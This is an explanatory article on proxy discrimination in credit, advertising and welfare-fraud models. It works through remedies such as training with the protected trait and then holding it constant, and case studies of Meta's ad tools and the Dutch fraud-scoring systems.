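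The formula explains the result in the town with two zip codes. In the case where only race drives default, Black borrowers default 10 percentage points more often than white borrowers wherever they live, so β is 10 points and the true weight of living in North is zero. For a yes-or-no feature, the covariance divided by the variance is the difference between the two places in the share of borrowers who are Black, which is 80% minus 20%, or 0.6. A model without race therefore gives North a weight of 10 × 0.6 = 6 points, the whole gap between the default rates of 18% and 12%. In the mixed case, place is worth 3 points and race 5, so North again gets 3 + 5 × 0.6 = 6 points.

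In an imaginary society that Žliobaitė uses as an example, monthly salary is 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. The data cover ten people, and the immigrants average 4 years of education against 6.6 for natives. A model that uses only education predicts a salary of 602 plus 128 per year. It adds the extra 28 because little education suggests that someone is an immigrant. Some natives lose out too, such as one with a single year of education, who earns 1,100 under the real rule but only 730 according to the model. An immigrant with ten years of education earns 1,500, and the model predicts 1,882.

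### Training with the trait, then holding it constant

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), the economists Pope and Sydnor proposed a two-step fix. The designer first trains the model with the protected trait included, so that the weights on the other features don't absorb the trait's effect. The model then scores everyone using the same value for the trait, usually the population average. Pope and Sydnor tested this on data from an American system for profiling unemployed workers, and reported that it removes proxy effects while keeping accuracy that a ban on the contentious features would lose. Prince and Schwarcz recommend the method as a promising remedy for proxy discrimination, though they expect it to be much harder to apply to complicated models.

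In the salary example, the repaired model predicts 750 plus 100 per year of education.

| | Immigrants' average | Natives' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual salaries | 900 | 1,660 | 760 |
| Model without ethnicity | 1,114 | 1,447 | 333 |
| Repaired model | 1,150 | 1,410 | 260 |

The repair removes 73 from the gap, which is the part that came from education acting as a proxy for ethnicity. It leaves 260, because immigrants in this society have 2.6 fewer years of education and each year is worth 100. If unfair schools caused that difference, the repair does not correct for it.

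Correcting the weights does not always change who is selected. In the town's race-only case, the repaired model gives everyone a 15% risk of default, regardless of zip code. In the mixed case, it gives North 16.5% and South 13.5%. A lender that rejects anyone above 17% would have rejected all of North before the repair and nobody after it. But a lender that rejects the riskier half of applicants still rejects all of North, and therefore four in five of the town's Black applicants.

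Complicated models have no single weight to hold constant, so Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, adapts the repair. He runs the model on each applicant as if they belonged to each ethnic group in turn, then averages the predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population. He tested this on about 2.07 million mortgage applications from 2018. Lenders had denied 9.5% of the Hispanic or Latino applicants, and he randomly switched approvals in this group to denials until that rate doubled. He then trained models on the altered decisions and set each model's threshold to deny about 7.2% of applicants overall.

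| Method | Hispanic or Latino applicants denied | AUC against altered decisions | AUC against original decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave ethnicity out | 17.3% | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| Average over ethnicity | 13.5% | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Penalize disparity during training | 10.9% | 0.688 | 0.704 |

Leaving ethnicity out preserved most of the added bias, because features such as county and property value contained enough information about it. Averaging removed more than half of the added bias. The penalty brought the denial rate closest to the original, but largely by making the predictions less informative, and it identified the fewest of the applicants whom lenders had originally denied.

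Tenev's figures also show that a measured loss of accuracy can be misleading. A model that used ethnicity openly scored 0.798 against the altered decisions, so averaging appears to lower accuracy by 0.028. Against the original decisions, the same model scored 0.780, slightly worse than the repaired one. The differences against the original decisions are tiny and Tenev gives no confidence intervals, so the fair conclusion is that the repair caused no detectable loss of accuracy there. The 0.028 drop reflects the repaired model's reduced ability to reproduce the bias. A real lender can test only against its past decisions, so it would see only the drop.

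The repair works less well when past bias operated through a proxy. In a second test, Tenev denied applicants from the neighborhoods with the highest Hispanic or Latino shares, whatever their own ethnicity. He then tried a method related to averaging that gives each applicant the more favorable of the predictions for the two ethnicities. It left about two thirds of the added denials of Hispanic or Latino applicants in place. Averaging over both ethnicity and county did much better, but it discards everything that county legitimately predicts, and the designer must already suspect that location is a proxy.

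### Deleting features instead

Many lenders would rather delete suspicious features than handle data on race. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) simulated the effect of deleting features, using mortgage applications from the Boston area in 1990. Those records show who got a loan but not who defaulted, so they simulated the defaults and matched the overall default rate to real data. They trained a random forest on 2,000 simulated borrowers with about fifty variables each, then predicted default for 2,000 new ones.

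The predicted risks differed between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers when the model included race, and leaving race out changed little. Leaving out race and the ten variables most correlated with it narrowed the differences but did not remove them. Gillis and Spiess present these results as graphs and warn against reading the numbers as facts about real lending.

The differences in Gillis and Spiess's simulation arose because the groups differed in characteristics other than race that affect default. The remaining variables were not acting as proxies for race, because the simulation gave race no direct effect on default. With β at zero, the omitted-variable term is also zero, so the other variables had no effect of race to absorb. Pope and Sydnor's repair should therefore leave the differences largely intact too. The simulation is good evidence that deleting features is a poor way to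 narrow a disparity, but it cannot show how much proxy discrimination occurs.

Removing race from a model's inputs can even widen a disparity. Gillis and Spiess give the example of credit scores that understate how reliable minority borrowers are because rating agencies overlook some of the lenders those borrowers use. A model can give those scores less weight for minority borrowers only if race is one of its inputs.

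Reading through a model's features is also an unreliable way to find proxies. Gillis and Spiess trained a simpler model, which selects a subset of the variables, on ten samples from the same population. The selected variables varied a great deal from sample to sample. The researchers plotted the predictions of three of these models, and each group's predicted risks looked much the same from one model to the next. An auditor looking for suspicious variables might therefore approve one model and reject another that gives each group similar predictions.

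### Testing and adjusting one feature at a time

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, published in November 2026, offers lenders a way to keep a suspicious feature in a modified form. The framework starts with a test of what Weerts and colleagues call proxy capacity. The test divides the feature's values into bands, finds the share of group members in each, and takes the highest. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches

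T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the population and B is how many times more common the band must be among members than among everyone else. With B at 19, the cutoff is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed cutoff of 95% would almost never catch a proxy for the smaller group.

Using the highest band rather than an average catches features that reveal a lot about a few people. In one of Sharma's synthetic datasets, 1% of people shared a particular value of a feature, and about 92% of them were group members. The feature's AUC for predicting membership was only 0.51, so a lender screening by AUC would have approved it.

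The test does not check whether the model uses a feature, so it can flag one that the model ignores. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) generally requires both the capacity to serve as a proxy and use as one. He warns that capacity can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag almost any feature.

When a feature fails the test, Sharma trains a second model, the adjuster, to calculate a correction from each person's other features. The lender adds the correction to the feature's original value and uses the sum instead. Training minimizes the highest group share in any band plus a penalty on the size of the corrections, weighted by λ, so a smaller λ allows bigger changes. Training the adjuster requires data on group membership, but scoring new applicants does not.

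Sharma tested the adjuster on 2018 census survey data from California, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The feature was education, and the group was people who gave their race as "some other race alone", about 12% of the sample. This group made up about 29% of those without a high school diploma, just over the 28% cutoff Sharma set by choosing a B of 3. The model had an AUC of 0.896 with education unchanged.

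| Version of the education feature | Highest group share in any band | AUC lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | – |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24% | 0.001 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16% | 0.002 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14% | 0.005 |
| Random noise added | 26% | 0.009 |
| Removed | 11% | 0.010 |

These losses are small, but education barely failed the test, and even removing it reduced performance by only about 0.01. In synthetic data, where the proxy features improved performance by 0.042 to 0.051, the adjusted versions kept 68% to 90% of that improvement. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

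Another, less encouraging reason the correction reduces accuracy so little is that a flexible enough lending model can learn to undo it. The correction depends only on a person's other features, which the model also has. If the adjuster adds five levels of education for everyone of a certain age and occupation, the model can subtract five for the same people and recover the original value. The adjusted feature and the others together therefore reveal exactly as much about race as before. A model cannot subtract random noise in this way, which helps explain why noise reduces accuracy so much more. Sharma acknowledges that the framework covers only single features, which leaves the problem of redundant encoding unsolved. A lender could adjust every feature that fails and still end up with a model that selects nearly the same people.

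### Auditing with guessed race

Lenders have to collect race and ethnicity for mortgages, which is why much of this research uses mortgage data. For other loans, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask, so auditors often guess a borrower's race from surname and address. The usual method starts with census data on the racial mix of people with the borrower's surname, then adjusts it for the share of each racial group that lives in the borrower's neighborhood. Federal regulators relied on such guesses in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans.

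In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (March 2026), Xin, Hooker and Huang measured the resulting errors in car insurance, where regulators are considering similar audits. They used the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who report their own race when they register. They matched each voter to the average premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code, then guessed the voter's race from first name, surname and address.

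Wrong guesses about race shrink a measured disparity because they mix the groups. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. About 22% of the people the method labeled Black were white, and 11% of those it labeled white were Black. If mixing were the only problem, the people labeled Black would average $2.08 above the true white average, and those labeled white would average $0.37 above it. The measured gap would be $1.71, about 36% too small.

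When Xin and colleagues compared actual premiums by guessed race, however, the gap was $3.42, about 29% too large. The guesses depend partly on address, so the method is more likely to label people Black in mostly Black areas and to label Black voters white in mostly white areas, where premiums tend to be lower. Adjusting for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment did not fix the error, as the gap was still $2.27 with guessed race and $1.74 with reported race. The data probably exaggerate the problem, since every premium was a zip code average and race could affect it mainly through address. But earlier studies of lending found errors in both directions, so an auditor can't correct for guessed race by assuming that the true gap is larger.

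Using guessed race also makes proxies harder to find. In one of Sharma's examples, a band that is really 95% group members appears to be only 86%, so the feature passes the test. Lowering the cutoff can compensate, but not when testing zip code, because the guesses already use people's addresses.

One way around the problem is for a third party to hold the data. Xin and colleagues point to British government work on trusted intermediaries, which could check a company's decisions against demographic records without giving the company those records. Gillis and Spiess propose that regulators run each lender's pricing rule on a sample of borrowers before the lender uses it. The results can depend heavily on the sample. In their simulation, one rule produced similar predictions for each racial group in the more rural areas around Boston and quite different ones in the county that includes the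 city.

Such a test can reveal a disparity, but it can't be used to retrain the model. Pope and Sydnor's repair requires race in the training data, so either the lender must have that data or an intermediary must do the training. Prince and Schwarcz worry that a lender who learns how well race predicts default may be tempted to use it deliberately. They also doubt that the repair is clearly legal, since it uses race to prevent racial discrimination. A law requiring the repair could face a constitutional challenge.

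## Facebook's tool for finding people similar to a customer list

Deleting protected traits from a model's inputs worked poorly in the simulated mortgage data. Facebook applied the same remedy to real users in 2019, when it built a second version of one of its advertising tools to ignore traits such as age and gender. The original remained available for other ads, so researchers could run both versions and compare them.

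### How the tool chooses people

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool helps businesses find new customers by searching for users who resemble the people on a seed list. A business can supply its existing customers' email addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matches to user accounts. Facebook can also compile the list from people who visited the business's website, installed its app or responded to its posts. The advertiser picks a country and an audience size, from 1% to 10% of that country's population.

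Being on the list serves as the label, and the audience size sets the threshold. The advertiser's stated target is likely customers, but the effective target is people like those on the list. The two differ whenever something other than demand shaped the list. A landlord who has turned away families with children will have few of them on his list of tenants, so the tool will tend to find him more childless people. (Searches for suspected militants have used a similar design, learning from a few known members of a group.)

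Facebook has a lot of information it can use to match people. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) against Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists profile details, group memberships, purchases in shops and the skin tone users chose for their cartoon avatars. It also lists the same kinds of information about users' friends, so some of the features are network features. In 2014 an executive told investors that the tool looked for people who shared age, demographics, likes and interests with an advertiser's current customers.

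### The same tool without the protected traits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook in March 2018 for letting landlords and estate agents hide housing ads from protected groups, and the company settled a year later. Facebook wrote in *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising* (2019) that such ads "should never be used to exclude or harm people". For housing, employment and credit ads, it replaced Lookalike Audiences with Special Ad Audiences. The new tool ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, zip code and the sex they were interested in. It could still use their region, profession, field of study and online behavior.

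Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested how much difference this made. They drew seed lists of 10,000 people from public voter records in New York and North Carolina, choosing each list by a single trait. From each list, they used each tool to create an audience equal to 1% of the US population. When testing sex and age, they paid to show both audiences the same bland ad for Google's search engine, then read Facebook's statistics on who saw it.

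When the seed list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through Lookalike Audiences were women, compared with 91.2% through Special Ad Audiences. When the list contained only men, the share of men was over 99% through Lookalike Audiences and over 95% through Special Ad Audiences.

For age, the two tools were almost identical when the list was young, and less so when it was older.

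| Age of everyone on the seed list | Ads shown to that age group, Lookalike | Ads shown to that age group, Special Ad |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| 25–34 | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 35–44 | 54.8% | 36.1% |
| 45–54 | 49.7% | 32.6% |
| 55–64 | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| 65 and over | 66.4% | 48.5% |

Sapiezynski and colleagues describe the new audiences as almost as biased by age as the old ones. This slightly overstates the bias for lists of older people, where deleting the traits clearly had some effect. Still, when everyone on the list was at least 65, 72% of the ads went to people over 54.

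These figures describe who saw the ad, which also depends on a second algorithm that chooses which members of an audience to show it to. When the list had equal numbers of men and women, about 70% of the people who saw the ad in the Lookalike audience were men. When a fifth of the list was aged 18–24 and the rest were over 64, about two thirds of the ads went to the younger group with either tool. The absolute numbers are therefore a poor guide to the make-up of the audiences. The comparison between the tools is more reliable because both sets of ads went through the same second algorithm.

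Facebook does not report the race or politics of people who see ads, so the researchers measured how much each audience overlapped with lists of voters. They uploaded separate lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters from North Carolina. They then excluded one list from an audience and recorded the drop in Facebook's estimate of how many people an ad could reach. The drop indicated how many voters on that list were in the audience. They did the same with registered Democrats and Republicans.

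| Seed list | Tool | Share of the same group in the audience | Share of the other group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White voters | Lookalike | 42.0% | 16.9% | 2.5 |
| White voters | Special Ad | 35.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 |
| Democrats | Lookalike | 51.6% | 31.8% | 1.6 |
| Democrats | Special Ad | 42.2% | 25.8% | 1.6 |
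| Republicans | Lookalike | 50.0% | 28.1% | 1.8 |
| Republicans | Special Ad | 47.0% | 25.0% | 1.9 |

By these ratios, the tool without protected traits was more skewed by race than the original. That was probably chance, since the researchers repeated the race test with 20 new lists for each group and found that Special Ad Audiences were slightly less skewed than the original tool's audiences. Most people in the audiences did not appear in the voter records, so Sapiezynski and colleagues consider the results on race suggestive rather than conclusive.

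The design also made the task unusually hard for a tool meant to avoid discrimination. The people on an all-female list were all registered voters in one state, but otherwise had little in common except their sex. A tool that looks for what they share will pick up on sex if any of its inputs reveal it (the redundant encoding described earlier). Real customers have other things in common, so a real customer list might produce a weaker skew.

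In a further test with a more realistic list, the researchers posed as an employer, Facebook, looking for people similar to its staff. They generated all 12,356,604 possible addresses with two to five letters before "@fb.com", and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. They also made a comparison list from random American phone numbers. They then used Special Ad Audiences to show the same job ad to people similar to those on each list. Men made up 88% of the viewers for the staff list and 54% for the random list. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the viewers for the staff list and 15% for the random list.

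An employer could reasonably have assumed that a tool with no data on age or sex would not do this. Sapiezynski and colleagues regarded the result as a natural consequence of how such systems work, and did not accuse Facebook of building the tool badly or breaking its settlement. But they criticized a rule that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was proposing at the time. The rule would have given companies a defense against disparate-impact claims if their models' inputs included no close substitutes for protected traits.

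### The government's case against Meta

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, after a HUD investigation. In announcing the suit, the department said it was its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint challenged the options that had let advertisers exclude groups by name, the lookalike tools, and the algorithm that chooses who in an audience sees an ad. It cited the published results for all-male lists. It also alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018, before the new tool existed, that removing protected traits from the inputs would not be enough.

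If that allegation is true, the company knew the effective target would barely change. The allegation also matters legally, because the government accused Meta of intentional discrimination as well as disparate impact. It argued that Meta still relied on user data that encoded protected traits. No court ruled on this argument, because the parties settled on the day the government sued.

In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $115,054, which was the maximum penalty and equal to about half a minute of its 2021 advertising revenue. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022 and not to return to Lookalike Audiences for them. Meta chose to withdraw the tool for job and credit ads as well. Its *Updating Special Ad Audiences for Housing, Employment and Credit Advertisers* (2022) described the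 tool as "an early way to address concerns" in a field that was still developing.

### The Variance Reduction System

Withdrawing the tool did not change the algorithm that chooses who in an audience sees an ad. Sapiezynski and colleagues had aimed job ads at a single audience that was roughly balanced by sex. The people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were 72% women, while those who saw one for artificial intelligence jobs were 66% men. The settlement therefore required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads.

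The VRS compares two groups. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms. The actual audience is the people who see this particular ad. For each sex or racial group g, let E be its share of all ads shown to the eligible audience in the past 30 days, and D its share of the showings of this ad. Then

variance = ½ × Σ |E − D|, summed over the groups.

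Suppose the people eligible to see an ad are 20% Black, 15% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other, and the ad's showings split 12%, 13%, 66% and 9%. The differences add up to 22 points, and the variance is half of that, 11%. This is the share of showings that would have to move to other groups for the ad's audience to match the eligible one. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code, much as lending auditors do.

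When the shares diverge, the VRS changes the bids Meta places for the advertiser in the automatic auction for each ad slot. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that the part of the system that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user's data and the latest variance, but not the user's race or sex. Raising the bid for some users and lowering it for others can change the racial mix only if the summary contains information about race, so the correction depends on the same redundancy that undermined Special Ad Audiences.

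The Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares the people who see an ad with the people eligible to see it, so it cannot correct a skew in the advertiser's own targeting. If an all-male seed list produced a 95% male audience, showing the ad to 95% men would count as almost perfect. Removing the lookalike tools from housing ads was therefore a necessary part of the settlement.

The targets apply to the share of housing ads whose variance is at most 10% or 5%. The Justice Department (2023) told the court that the targets would rise in three steps over 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks the results every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the department approved it. The results below are for ads shown more than 1,000 times. Guidehouse reported the first set in 2023 and the second in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

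| Variance | Target, April 2023 | First result | Final target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and Guidehouse's calculations exactly matched Meta's. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so the match mainly confirms the arithmetic. Using artificial data, Guidehouse also found that the results are sensitive to how confident Meta must be before it assigns someone to a racial group.

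Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the VRS. They showed ads for products such as golf, hair care and insurance to lists of North Carolina voters, and switched the VRS on for one copy of each ad by labeling it as housing. In all 18 pairs of ads that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. For sex, the variance was under 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

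The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average results of the ads that used the VRS. Those ads' results were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the VRS makes delivery more uniform, but weaker evidence that delivery matches the true eligible audience.

### Meta's position and the critics' reply

In a separate case, *Onuoha v. Facebook*, the company had argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". By 2022 it was taking some responsibility for delivery. Meta's *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) describes the planned VRS as unprecedented in the advertising industry and a significant technological advance. When the VRS launched, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) added that the system would measure and correct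 each audience throughout a campaign. Meta also voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, replies that the system falls short of minimum standards. Her explainer for Upturn, a civil-rights technology group, draws on Imana and colleagues' analysis. The main objection is that the VRS counts showings instead of people. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance by sex is zero. The system also covers only race and sex, leaving out other protected traits such as disability and national origin.

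Another objection is that the targets count every ad equally, however often it is shown. The agreement lets Meta leave 19% of housing ads above the 10% limit for race. Imana and colleagues calculated that in a sample of political ads, the 19% shown most often accounted for 79% of all showings. Counting ads equally therefore leaves a loophole in the agreement, though neither they nor Ebadolahi offer evidence that Meta has used it.

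The evidence on cost is stronger. With the same budget, ads under the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair-care ad, fewer people in both groups saw it, so the VRS narrowed the gap partly by reducing the ad's reach. Imana and colleagues evened out delivery at lower cost by splitting the ad budget instead, which also reached more people in every group than the VRS did.

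Meta's voluntary extension of the VRS to job and credit ads also looks weak. Black users made up 60–65% of those shown the hair-care ad without the VRS, 55–60% when it was labeled as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when it was labeled as housing. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, though the difference was consistent.

There is little public information about the period since. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering the summer of 2024. *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025), the department's page for compliance news, still had a January 2025 date a year later. Meta has kept its special rules for housing and job ads. It widened the credit category in January 2025 to cover financial products and services generally, according to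 its *Ads and Commerce* pages for developers. The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended it, it no longer requires Meta to run the VRS, submit to outside checks or keep lookalike tools out of housing ads.

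## Fraud checks on welfare claimants and students in the Netherlands

Rotterdam and Amsterdam tried to find welfare fraud by looking for people similar to those investigators had already caught, much as Facebook's software looked for people similar to an advertiser's known customers. Rotterdam used 315 features, and Amsterdam used 15 that it had chosen carefully to avoid discrimination. DUO, the national agency that pays student grants, used a simple rule with three criteria and no machine learning. The authorities have since withdrawn all three systems.

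Dutch fraud checks have attracted much attention because of an earlier scandal. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) recounts that in 2013 the tax authority began using a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate, with "non-Dutch nationality" as one of its criteria. Officials treated many parents harshly over minor errors or none at all, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

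### Rotterdam's 315 features

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017, the city ranked them using a classifier it had built with the consulting firm Accenture, and it typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Officials checked bank statements or visited people's homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts and large demands for repayment.

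Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the system. Rotterdam handed over the model and its code but withheld the training data, then accidentally disclosed real records in the code behind some charts. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the newsroom used these records in its 2023 investigation with WIRED magazine.

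The features included each person's age, sex, neighborhood, money troubles, length of last relationship and history of appointments with the welfare office. About 20 features concerned language, including one that recorded which of 265 languages the person spoke. Others recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on people's appearance. The model combined 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person and corrected some of the errors left by the trees before it.

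The journalists tested the features in two ways, counting anyone in the top tenth of scores as flagged. They first compared people who had a trait with people who did not. Then, to isolate the effect of the trait itself, they made copies of the records that differed only in that trait, for example with everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and scored both.

When everyone's Dutch language skills were set to poor, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they were set to good. It flagged women 1.25 times as often as men, and people with money troubles more than twice as often as people without. Age mattered most. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with younger people scoring higher.

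Parents appeared in the flagged group 1.7 times as often as their numbers would predict. When the journalists changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child, the figure fell to 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from features that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. The effects of different traits also added up, and the model flagged people more than five times as often when everyone in the data was made a migrant mother as when everyone was made a single Dutch man.

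The journalists didn't have the labels, so they couldn't check whether the groups with higher scores had also broken the rules more often. Their tests are good evidence of whom the model selected, but they don't show how often it was wrong about each group.

### What past investigations teach a classifier

Rotterdam's labels came from earlier investigations, which had marked each person as "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered many kinds of "illegality". People on welfare must report changes in their finances or living situation, so someone who forgot to do so could get the same label as someone who lied.

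The people the city had investigated were also not typical claimants. It had picked some at random, but it chose others because of anonymous tips, the model's earlier rankings, or "theme" investigations of a particular group, such as young men in one neighborhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of those picked at random.

Mixing these sources can make groups look different when they are not. Suppose that men and women break the rules equally often, that tips prove right 60% of the time, and that theme investigations find something 20% of the time. The city investigates 1,000 women, 900 after tips and 100 in theme investigations, and 1,000 men, 100 after tips and 900 in theme investigations. It would catch 560 of the women and 240 of the men. A classifier trained on these records would treat being a woman as a strong sign of fraud. Braun and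 colleagues describe the same mechanism, but they could not tell which groups it affected in Rotterdam. Because the city retrained the model every year, any such error could also affect whom it investigated next, and therefore the next set of labels.

The records included especially few young people. A representative set would have included about 880 people under 27, but Rotterdam's had 52. The model still relied on age more than on any other feature, and it scored this age group as the riskiest.

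The city's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that find something, that share would rise from 21% to about 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, since 11 extra cases per 100 investigations would be useful to a fraud team, though about two thirds of the people investigated would still have done nothing wrong.

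Rotterdam said it was targeting people who were breaking the welfare rules, but in practice it targeted people who resembled those it had caught before. They were younger people, parents, people short of money and people who struggled with Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent advisory body, regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination based on origin.

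Rotterdam had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but confirmed that it never used the code. The city changed which features the model used four times before suspending it in 2021. According to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had by then found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data risked biased results. Rotterdam later acknowledged that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

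### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to an investigator. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened, drawing on the city's documents and on tests the city ran for the journalists.

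The designers left out gender, nationality, ethnic background and other protected traits, though they knew some of the remaining 15 features might act as proxies for them. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score.

The labels still came from past investigations. Smart Check's stated aim was to find applications with errors, but its label was "investigation-worthy", a judgment the city admitted was subjective. The model therefore learned to find applications like those staff had previously judged worth investigating.

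Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
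|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last because a flag against them was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalize the second measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

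That choice ruled out equality on some of the other measures. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled worth investigating. If the model wrongly flags the same share of all applicants in both groups, then unless that share is zero, a blameless non-Dutch applicant is still more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants are blameless.

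To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so the model gained less from features that happened to reveal nationality. The share of applicants wrongly flagged became almost the same for both groups. However, the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. So did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

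The City of Amsterdam listed equal treatment as one of the new method's advantages in its public register of algorithms, citing its analysis of bias. It promised to decide after a pilot whether the method was better for residents. From June to August 2023, the model screened every incoming application.

The bias returned, but now the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, although the city had wanted fewer, and they were about as likely to find a problem as the caseworkers' investigations had been. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

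The extra investigations probably came from a threshold that was too low for live use. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If 7% is the true share and the model's scores were accurate probabilities for data split half and half, the city's threshold of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of only about 9%. Rotterdam's training data had a similar imbalance, but the city investigated a fixed number of people from the top of a ranking, so inflated scores could not increase the number investigated.

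A higher threshold would have solved the problem of too many investigations, but it would not obviously have fixed the reversed bias, which nobody has fully explained. Chance may account for part of the reversal, since the test lasted only three months, or the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data. The evidence is also weaker because the city ran the journalists' tests itself and could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

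The caseworkers had biases too. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, but they seem to have wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones. The first model's bias against foreigners, which arose without any data on nationality, was therefore not simply a copy of the caseworkers' mistakes.

### Three criteria for student grants

DUO paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents, and it wanted to find those who claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 it gave every student a risk score based on three factors. Students scored higher if they were younger, attended vocational college or lived near their parents. Staff then decided whom to check more closely, sometimes with a home visit. Students who failed a check could have to repay the grant and pay a fine.

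Origin is not one of the criteria, but distance from parents, which has an obvious connection to the fraud in question, correlates strongly with migration background. Combining criteria can also widen the differences between groups. Suppose that each of three criteria applies to 50% of one group and 35% of another, independently of the other two. All three then apply to 12.5% of the first group and 4.3% of the second, so a modest difference on each criterion becomes an almost threefold difference at the top of the scale.

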